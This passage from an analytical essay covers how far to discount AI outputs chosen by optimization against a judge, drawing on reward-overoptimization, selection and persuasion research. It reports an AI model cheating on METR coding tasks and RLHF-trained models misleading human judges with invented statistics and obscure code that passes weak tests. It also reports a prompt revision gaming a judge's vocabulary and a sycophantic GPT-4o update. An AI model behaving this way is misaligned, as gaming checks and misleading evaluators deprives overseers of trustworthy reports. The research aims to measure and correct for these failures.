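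The formula also assumes that the strategies are independent, but an analyst usually tries many versions of one idea. Bailey and López de Prado suggest replacing M related trials with an equivalent number of independent ones:

N = ρ + (1 − ρ)·M

Here ρ is the average correlation between the trials. N is 1 when the trials are all identical (ρ = 1) and equals M when they are unrelated (ρ = 0).

Between those extremes, the average can be badly misleading. Suppose an analyst tries 1,000 strategies made up of 10 unrelated ideas, each in 100 nearly identical versions. Two strategies chosen at random come from the same idea about 10% of the time, so ρ is about 0.1 and the formula gives roughly 900 independent trials, when there are only 10. With the other figures unchanged, 900 trials give a DSR of 65%, and 10 give 99%. López de Prado and Michael Lewis later proposed grouping similar strategies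 into clusters and counting the clusters. This would handle the example correctly, but the count depends on how similar two strategies must be to count as one.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Thomas Wiecki and colleagues compared the results of 888 strategies from the trading platform Quantopian on past prices with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio on past prices explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Later results fell further short when a strategy's author had run more tests on past prices, so the amount of searching helped predict the discount, unlike with ImageNet.

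### When cheating decides the score

All these checks assume that people agree on how to score the fresh test. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble with scoring when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Here it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

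Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR had more than 100 coding tasks and normally counts a rule-breaking attempt as a failure. The result changed drastically under other scoring methods.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
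| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

Excluding the cheating attempts removed much of the data on long tasks, so the interval is wide. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest and lies far beyond the range where the tasks give reliable results. According to R&D World, METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The true ability may be higher than 11.3 hours, since the model might have completed some tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. It may also be lower, because any cheating METR didn't detect still counted as success.

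## Experiments with human judges

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their gold-model experiments is that they leave out the gap between what labellers approve and what people want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If the people giving the feedback believe the hand is grasping the ball, a reward model trained on their judgments learns the same mistake.

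When a reward model stands in for a person, the discount on its score therefore has two parts:

score − true value = (score − person's rating) + (person's rating − true value)

The second part of the discount is the label–intent gap, and it is the only part that applies when someone has read a convincing argument and wonders how far to trust her own opinion of it.

### Preference at measured levels of optimization

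In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the first part with people. Their models summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well with the reward model.

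To test the effect of stronger optimization, the researchers trained a series of summarizers with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each summarizer's output with summaries that the posts' own authors had written. Labellers liked the summaries more after a little optimization, but with further optimization their preference dropped below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, their actual preference fell as the predicted preference rose. One of the summarizers was 250 nats from its starting point, or more than 5 nats per token.

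Because the researchers recorded both KL divergence and preference, their curves show how much to discount the reward model's score at each KL, taking people's preference as the true value. This discount is for an early version of their reward model. When they switched to best-of-n, selection by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner than selection by any of their reward models, and at a much lower level of preference.

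The researchers also tried to reduce the label–intent gap. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. This is good evidence that the two groups applied the same standard, but both groups could still have missed the same false statements.

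Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, tested selection more directly. Their largest model wrote 64 answers to a question, and a reward model picked one. People preferred that answer to a single unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model instead, the figure was only 58%.

The KL divergence, calculated from the number of candidates, is 3.17 nats. On the reward model's scale, a difference between two scores is the log odds that people will prefer one answer to the other, so 68% corresponds to a gain of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, which is roughly 0.24 per nat. To turn this gain into a discount, we would also need to know how much selection raised the reward model's own score.

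Nakano and colleagues also measured truth separately, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The largest model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The smaller models gave true and informative answers less often. But the researchers had paired the smallest model with best-of-4, the middle one with best-of-16 and the largest with best-of-64, so the difference could come from selection, model size or both.

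In the preference tests against other WebGPT answers, each answer came with quotations from web pages so that labellers could judge its accuracy without doing their own research. The quotations help labellers notice claims that the sources don't support, but they have little chance of noticing when a source itself is wrong.

### Why approval can't reveal a fooled judge

An experiment that measures success by the judge's own verdict counts an output that fools her as a success. In the street example, 21 of every hundred drafts are convincing, and one of those 21 exploits a blind spot. The best of n drafts therefore convinces the reader with probability 1 − 0.79^n.

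| Drafts | Reader convinced | Convinced by a sound draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 20% | 1 point |
| 14 | 96% | 83% | 13 points |
| 64 | Nearly 100% | 53% | 47 points |

Someone who recorded only the second column would conclude that more selection always helps. Stiennon and colleagues saw human preference fall because their reward model made mistakes that people could recognize. When people make the same mistakes as the reward model, their preference keeps rising.

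Something similar happened with a GPT-4o update. Users in the trials had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it in 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI's account doesn't include the update's KL divergence or a measure of how much worse its advice became, so we can't calculate a discount from it.

### One rater checked against the others

Some of a judge's errors become visible when other people rate the same text. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. They treated one rater's scores as the evaluator's scores and the average of the other raters' scores as the true value. They then weighted each existing text in proportion to e^(t × score), without generating new ones, so that highly rated texts became more common as t grew.

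For a small amount of optimization, we can work out the effect from a few properties of the ratings.

1. Raising t slightly from zero changes the average true value by about t times the covariance between score and true value.
2. The KL divergence K is about t²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the rater's scores. So t is about √(2K)/σ.
3. The average true value therefore rises by about √(2K) × covariance/σ.
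4. By the same reasoning, the rater's own average score rises by about √(2K) × σ. If both use the same scale, the difference between the two is the growth in the discount.

If true values and errors are independent and both have variance 1, as in the section on random errors, then σ is 1.41 and the covariance is 1. At 0.1 nats, the rater's score rises by 0.63 and the true value by 0.32, so half the gain is error, which matches the shrinkage formula.

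Choi and colleagues added a second term, proportional to K, to account for the bend in the curve. They estimated both terms from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. The table gives their results at 0.1 nats, in each collection's own units. For the last column, they assumed that a rater's errors are unrelated to the text's quality.

| Texts | Actual gain | Average error of the prediction | Average error if rating errors are assumed unrelated to quality |
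|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.088 |
| Translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.623 |
| Stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The last column and the simple shrinkage formula both assume independent errors, and that assumption did badly on two of the three collections. Part of the failure may come from the small number of other raters, whose average is itself noisy and so makes true quality look more variable than it is. Either way, someone who wants to discount her own ratings would do better to measure how they relate to other people's than to assume independent errors.

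In principle, these data give a discount for a human evaluator at a known KL divergence, but they cover a tiny range. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions mainly up to 0.1 nats, while picking the better of two drafts already produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. A language model they trained on preferences achieved only about half the gain that reweighting would have achieved at the same KL, although the true values in that test came from a second reward model, not people. If all the raters share a blind spot, the average of the other raters has the same error as the rater being tested.

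### Answers that fool judges with little time

Researchers need tasks with known answers to detect shared errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) uses two such tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model that was itself trained on people's judgments.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Other readers with no time limit had already established the correct answers. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The correct answer came from a larger set of tests, 34 per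 problem on average.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge the answers a 7-billion-parameter model gave before and after RLHF. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version had written an answer. For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, one with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other with a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

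| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. If the share of approved answers is the evaluator's score and the share of correct answers is the true value, training increased the discount by nearly the amount in the second column. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

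The judges did worse the second time, but not simply because they were less careful. When judging programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most judges got worse individually, including 90% of those judging programs. When the researchers trained a model on the true verdicts instead, its answers became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that mistakes in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

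The judges' comments and tests show how training changed the outputs. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version sometimes wrote nonsense, while the trained version invented plausible statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the judge's tests caught an error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but found none in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

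The programming result depends on a deliberately weak reward. The researchers noticed that judges typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the full set. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. A developer who could run more tests during training would presumably see a smaller effect. The reading results are harder to dismiss because Chatbot Arena votes are a widely used source of feedback.

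The main text gives no KL divergence for any of the trained models, so we can't calculate a discount per nat. Even with one figure for each model, we wouldn't know how the discount grows with KL. Suppose the programming model had moved 10 nats. If the discount grows in proportion to KL, a model that has moved 2.5 nats needs an extra discount of 3.6 points. If it grows with the square root, as the average error did in the worst-case bound, the extra discount is 7.2 points. Repeating the human tests at several points in training would show how the discount grows.

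### Choosing replies for persuasiveness

Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how much selection they applied in their persuasion experiments, choosing from 12 candidate replies per turn in the second study and 20 in the third. They also had a language model with web access rate the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of claims, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

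In the second study, selection on the open-source models raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Selection moved each turn by 1.57 nats, or about 11 nats over an average conversation of seven turns. Accuracy therefore fell by about 0.2 points per nat.

This is the nearest thing to a discount per nat from an experiment with people, but it falls short in several ways. Participants reported how far they agreed with a political statement, not how accurate or well argued the conversation was, so we can't subtract a share of accurate claims from a change in agreement. No one measured whether the participants' new opinions were better or worse supported than their old ones. The experiment also tested only one number of candidates, which gives an average rate but doesn't show where the damage begins.

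That rate doesn't hold for other models either. For the commercial models in the second study, choosing among 12 replies had no measurable effect on persuasion (−0.08 points). In the third study, choosing among 20 raised it by 0.80 points. The larger number of candidates might explain the difference, but the two studies also used partly different models, and the researchers never compared 12 with 20 on the same model.

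Other ways of optimizing for persuasion affected accuracy differently. When the researchers trained the open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, persuasion hardly changed, but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The two versions were about the same size but differed in the training OpenAI had given them, so the largest loss of accuracy came from a kind of optimization whose strength outsiders can't measure.

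The models seem to have persuaded people by making more claims, and to have made more mistakes as they did so. The evidence suggests that the false claims themselves did not help. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

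When discounting a more convincing text, a reader can't assume that any particular sentence in it is more likely to be a lie, but the number of errors may still grow quickly. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

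### AI against practised persuaders

People spend their lives judging arguments from other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives some evidence of how well that experience carries over to arguments from AI. The researchers had AI systems and several groups of people try to persuade members of the public in text conversations about British policy. The table shows each group's effect on opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

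| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising charity donations.

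The AI's replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Readers can guard against an advantage that depends on length and speed more easily than against an unfamiliar kind of manipulation, because they can see how long a text is and take their time over it. But a text can mislead without manipulating anyone, and a long one is harder to check.

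The researchers prompted commercial models to argue with facts and evidence, a strategy that had worked well in the earlier experiments. They did not train the models further for persuasion or report choosing among candidate replies. The result therefore reflects an unknown amount of training by the developers, and it measures persuasion rather than error, so a discount per nat can't be derived from it. It still shows that even an unselected first draft from one of these models comes from a source that is more persuasive than elite debaters.

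### Varying the selection and measuring the error

An experiment to estimate a discount for human judgment would have to vary the number of candidates or the KL divergence over a useful range, show people the winning outputs, and check their judgments against a separate standard of truth. No published experiment appears to have done all of this. Stiennon and colleagues varied the optimization but had no separate standard, while Wen and colleagues had one but compared only two levels of training.

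Researchers have come closer with language models as judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), several judges scored the same 1,920 candidate programs, and unit tests established which ones were correct. The paper reports how far each judge overrated the winner of a best-of-16 selection. Llama 3.1 8B underrated the winner by 0.106 when given strict instructions, and overrated it by 0.722 when given lenient instructions that differed by a single word. The candidates, the number drawn and the correct verdicts were the same in both cases.

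If people's verdicts are nearly as sensitive to instructions, a discount measured under one set of instructions would be of little use under another. The same experiments tested whether judges did better when they worked out their own solution before judging someone else's, a remedy human readers might also try. It helped the judges that could solve the problems and made the weakest judge worse.

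The missing experiment would take many hours of judging, but it is feasible. To distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 50% with the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), researchers need about 390 judgments of wrong answers at each level of selection. Four levels, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, would take about 1,560 judgments, or 260 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' study. Judges would also have to see correct answers so that they couldn't simply reject everything, and this might double the total.

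## What a recipient can find out about an output's selection history

A discount measured on best-of-64 winners helps a reader only if she knows that she is reading one. Suppose she comes across the argument about the street in her local newspaper. At least six kinds of selection may have shaped it.

| Stage | What may have happened | Who could have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | The developer rewarded texts that readers rated highly | The developer |
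| Tuning of the judge | The developer adjusted the approval model until its favourites did well with readers | The developer |
| Revision of the prompt | A company that sells the system to campaigners rewrote its standing instructions until drafts scored better | That company |
| Discarded candidates | The system wrote 64 drafts and returned one | The developer or that company |
| Retries | A campaigner asked ten times and kept the text she liked best | The campaigner |
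| Publication | The editor printed one letter out of 200 | The newspaper |

Nobody in this chain has the whole record. The campaigner can count her own retries, but she gets one text per request and can't see whether the system discarded 63 others. The editor doesn't know how many times she retried or whether the system discarded any texts.

### Selection that accumulates

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) is a theoretical paper that distinguishes three processes. It reports no new experiments with language models.

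- *Selection-induced concentration*: a fixed procedure picks high-scoring outputs from a fixed system, as when the approval model picks the best of 64 drafts.
- *Fixed-evaluator adaptation*: someone repeatedly revises the system's weights or prompt to score better with an evaluator that stays the same.
- *Co-adaptation*: the evaluator changes too. For example, the developer repairs a weakness that the system had exploited, and the next round of optimization responds to the repair.

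A count of candidates describes only selection-induced concentration, where each request starts with 64 new drafts and a discount measured last month still applies. Under fixed-evaluator adaptation, the discount can grow from month to month while the count stays at 64. Under co-adaptation, a score of 8 may mean something different after every repair to the evaluator, so the reader would also need to know which version produced the score.

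An exploit can persist even if nobody changes the model's weights. Wahi gives shared memory, a revised judge prompt and a tuned selection setting as examples of what can carry information from one call to the next. In one production system, an automatic prompt revision adopted the vocabulary that the judge preferred. The share of outputs whose stated reasons satisfied the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Even a first draft written with that prompt would then have had the undeserved advantage.

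Small revisions can add up to a large effect. If each accepted revision multiplies the share of blind-spot drafts by 1.5, ten revisions raise it from 1% to 58%. Wahi notes that limiting the size of each edit doesn't limit the total effect.

Stages can also amplify each other. If a new prompt raises the share of blind-spot drafts from 1% to 3% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats. But when the approval model then picks the best of 64, the chance that it returns a blind-spot draft rises from 47% to 86%. If the developer then trains the model to imitate those winners, 86% of its first drafts will exploit the blind spot, and all of them could accurately be labeled "first draft, no selection".

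### Why the stages don't simply add up

That label is accurate because its base policy is the retrained model. To measure from an earlier starting point, we have to combine the stages. Let C be the earliest policy, B the policy after one stage and A the policy after two.

1. For any text, A's probability divided by C's is (A/B) × (B/C), so log(A/C) = log(A/B) + log(B/C).
2. We average both sides over texts from A. The left side becomes KL(A‖C), and the first term on the right becomes KL(A‖B).
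3. This gives KL(A‖C) = KL(A‖B) + the average under A of log(B/C).

The last term would equal KL(B‖C) if we averaged over texts from B. But the second stage may raise or lower the probability of the texts that the first stage made more common.

In the street example, C could be the system's single drafts, B the best of 64 drafts, and A the campaigner's favourite among ten texts from B. Taken separately, the two stages contribute 3.17 and 1.40 nats, which total 4.58 if added before rounding. The actual divergence depends on the campaigner's taste.

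| How the campaigner ranks the ten texts | KL from a single draft |
|---|---|
| In the same order as the approval model | 5.46 nats |
| In an unrelated order | 4.58 nats |
| In the opposite order | 2.68 nats |

If she ranks texts as the approval model does, her pick is the best of 640 drafts. If she ranks them in the opposite order, her retries reduce the result's distance from an ordinary draft below the initial 3.17 nats.

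Limits on the largest density ratio are easier to combine because they multiply. The limits of 64 for the system's drafts and 10 for her retries give an overall limit of 640, regardless of which drafts she prefers.

The most useful base policy for a discount is one whose outputs the reader knows how to judge. If she has carefully checked a hundred first drafts from the current model, her experience already reflects its approval training, so she needs to count only any optimization after that. If she learned to judge arguments from letters that people wrote, she needs the distance from human writing. A model trained only to imitate people could stand in for human writing, but the distance from that model would include harmless differences, such as knowledge of more recent events.

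Distance from the base policy doesn't measure error, even if the recipient uses the right base policy. In one of Wahi's examples, the base policy is equally likely to produce any of three worthless outputs, and the evaluator gives one of them a point. A policy 0.28 nats away that makes this output less likely has an average error of 0.15 points, while a policy only 0.013 nats away that makes it more likely has an average error of 0.4.

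### Estimating the divergence from outside

Outsiders seldom have both models' probabilities, and Wahi warns that estimates for whole texts can also be expensive or noisy.

A single text gives a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. If training shifts each token's probabilities slightly and independently, a text's log ratio is roughly normal, with a variance of twice the KL divergence. At 0.02 nats per token, 500-token texts have a mean log ratio of 10 nats and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a single text commonly gives anything from 1 to 19 nats. Averaging 100 texts would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45, but that isn't possible here because the newspaper printed only one.

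The best-of-n estimator that Beirami and colleagues proposed can also be noisy. For a single winner, the estimate lies between zero and the standard formula's value, so at n = 64 its standard deviation is at most 1.59 nats. Averaging reduces the standard deviation only with the square root of the number of winners, so in the worst case it would take about 250 winners to reduce it to 0.1 nats. Beirami and colleagues give a requirement that grows much more slowly with precision, but their bound doesn't support it. This noise matters little when drafts rarely repeat.

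A reader can't tell from a text's probability under the base policy whether it was chosen as the best of 64 drafts. To look for signs of selection, the reader would have to generate many drafts, score them with the approval model and see where the text ranks. If it outscores 98.5% of them, a best-of-64 winner would be about 25 times as likely as a first draft to land at that rank. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the number of drafts it was chosen from is 66, but a 95% interval runs from about 2 to 244.

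Harmless habits such as British spelling also add to the divergence, and a long text repeats them many times. Suppose the base policy writes "do not" and "don't" equally often, and the trained model chooses the contraction 90% of the time. Each choice contributes

0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

In an article with 40 such choices, contractions alone contribute 14.7 nats, as much as picking the best of 6.7 million drafts. Raising only the share of blind-spot drafts, from 1% to 47%, contributes 1.5 nats.

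One remedy is to compare the distributions of scores instead of texts, so that habits unrelated to the score contribute nothing. This requires samples from both policies and the evaluator's scores for them, but no model probabilities. For best-of-n without ties, the result equals the full KL divergence. But the comparison would miss training that replaced sound arguments with equally convincing unsound ones.

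### What to conclude from silence

A reader who can't measure an output's selection history might still learn something from a developer's decision not to disclose it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but can't lie. In equilibrium, the buyer learns everything that matters to her decision. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

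1. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would.
2. The buyer understands his motives, so her estimates are right on average.
3. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can't be too high either.

Suppose developers fall into five equally common groups, whose texts deserve discounts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. If none of them disclosed their selection histories, the reader would subtract the average, 2 points, from every text. Developers in the groups at 0 and 1 would therefore disclose. The reader would then subtract 3 points from any text without a history, so the group at 2 would disclose as well. The group at 3 would follow for the same reason, and only the group at 4 would have no reason to disclose.

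This depends on the reader knowing that the developers have records. If half of each group kept none, the process stops early. The reader then subtracts about 2.4 points from a text without a history, and developers at 3 and 4 who have records withhold them, since she can't tell them apart from developers who have none. It also depends on disclosure not harming the developer, but a real developer may want to protect trade secrets.

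Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can detect concealment, including whether a claim to have reported everything is true. He suggests studying a salesman whose number of observations is random and unverifiable, but doesn't analyze that case. The number of drafts behind an output is similarly hard to verify. A developer can prove that it drew at least 64 drafts by producing them, but it can't easily prove that it drew no more. If a small number makes the output look better, any developer can claim to have drawn only one draft.

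Choosing from fewer drafts isn't always better for the reader. Once the street argument has convinced her, it has a 95% chance of being sound if it was a first draft, 86% if it was the best of 14 and 53% if it was the best of 64. Before she reads it, though, the best of 14 is the most likely of the three to be both sound and convincing. An undisclosed count could therefore suggest too much selection or too little, depending on whether she considers it before or after reading the argument.

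Real people may also draw the wrong conclusion. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. Someone reading a letter in a newspaper seldom gets feedback on whether its argument was sound.

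### When selected evidence is more informative

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable observations he has, and the buyer takes this selection into account. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether such evidence is better or worse than the same amount of random evidence. One of their examples is a French teaching examination in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer.

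In the street example, the reader wants to know how strong the overall case for closing the street is. Each draft's persuasiveness is that strength plus independent noise, and she sees the most persuasive of k drafts. She knows k, so she subtracts the average inflation that comes from picking the best of k. The count matters here because all the drafts reflect the same underlying strength, unlike when each draft has its own true value and a known score. The noise that remains after the subtraction limits how precise her evidence is.

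| Distribution of the noise | Standard deviation for one random draft | Standard deviation for the top draft of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.45 |
| Gumbel | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.28 |
| Power law with tail 1/x³ | 0.87 | 3.7 |

With normal noise, the best of 64 is more informative than a random draft, because very high values are rare and the maximum falls within a narrow range. With exponential noise, it is less informative. The Gumbel distribution lies exactly between them. Its cumulative distribution is F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), and the highest of k draws has

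F(x)^k = exp(−k·e^(−x)) = F(x − log k)

Selection therefore shifts the noise up by log k without changing its shape. For a single observation, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that more selection helps across a broad class of decisions if the logarithm of −log F is concave, and hurts if it is convex. Their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as the power law's, but they cite an earlier result that does, and it also shows that the maximum becomes more spread out.

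Under normal noise, the benefit depends on the reader knowing k at least roughly. If she mistakes the best of 64 drafts for a first draft, she overestimates the case by 2.34 standard deviations of the noise. If she thinks k is 64 when it is 128, her estimate is too high by only 0.25 standard deviations. With exponential noise of the same standard deviation, the same mistake makes it too high by 0.69.

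Di Tillio and colleagues also let the sender choose k secretly. In equilibrium, the evaluator works out how many observations the sender would find worth collecting and corrects for that number. If the noise is normal and observations cost little enough, she does better with a single selected observation than with any number of random ones she would have been willing to pay for. She can also benefit from refusing to look at the full sample, since reading it takes time. To make the same correction, a newspaper reader would need to know the campaigner's costs and motives, and that the noise is close to normal. A few blind-spot drafts would be enough to violate the normality assumption.

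### Statements, logs and fresh checks

Developers and researchers disclose different parts of an output's selection history. Hackenburg and colleagues and the WebGPT researchers stated how many candidates they chose from, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gave no KL divergence. System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place for such figures. To interpret a KL figure, a recipient would also need to know the base policy, the length of the texts and any selection applied after training. For a count, they would need the scorer's version and any feedback given between attempts.

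| Source | What the recipient can learn | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | The stages that the developer knows about and reports | Omissions, and selection by users and publishers |
| Audited log | How many drafts the system recorded, with prompts, scorer versions and feedback | Drafts that someone produced elsewhere, and the size of the discount |
| Fresh held-out check | The average discount for the whole chain | Errors that the new checker shares with the old evaluator |

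Wahi recommends keeping logs of candidates, prompt versions, scorer versions and the origin of training data, and testing the combined system even when someone has already tested each part. An auditor could use such a log to confirm that a developer drew exactly 64 drafts within the logged system. To turn that number into a discount, the reader would still need a calibration for the same kind of text and evaluator.

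A recipient can use a fresh check to estimate the discount without knowing the history. Suppose experts carefully assess 100 texts that came through the same chain. If the shortfall in quality has a standard deviation of 2 points across texts, they can estimate the average discount with a standard error of 0.2 points. This estimate includes the effect of stages that nobody reported. Wahi separates fresh inputs from fresh evaluators because they catch different errors. If the same readers judge new texts, any blind spot they share will stay hidden. Detecting tuning to the old texts requires new texts, even if the judges are new. The experts would have to repeat the check after any change to the prompt, the model or the scorer.

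A developer could also select among the checks. If it commissions ten and publishes the most favourable, the reported discount will be about 0.3 points too small on average, even if every assessor is honest. To correct for this, the reader needs a log of how many checks took place, just as an investor needs the number of strategies tried to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio.
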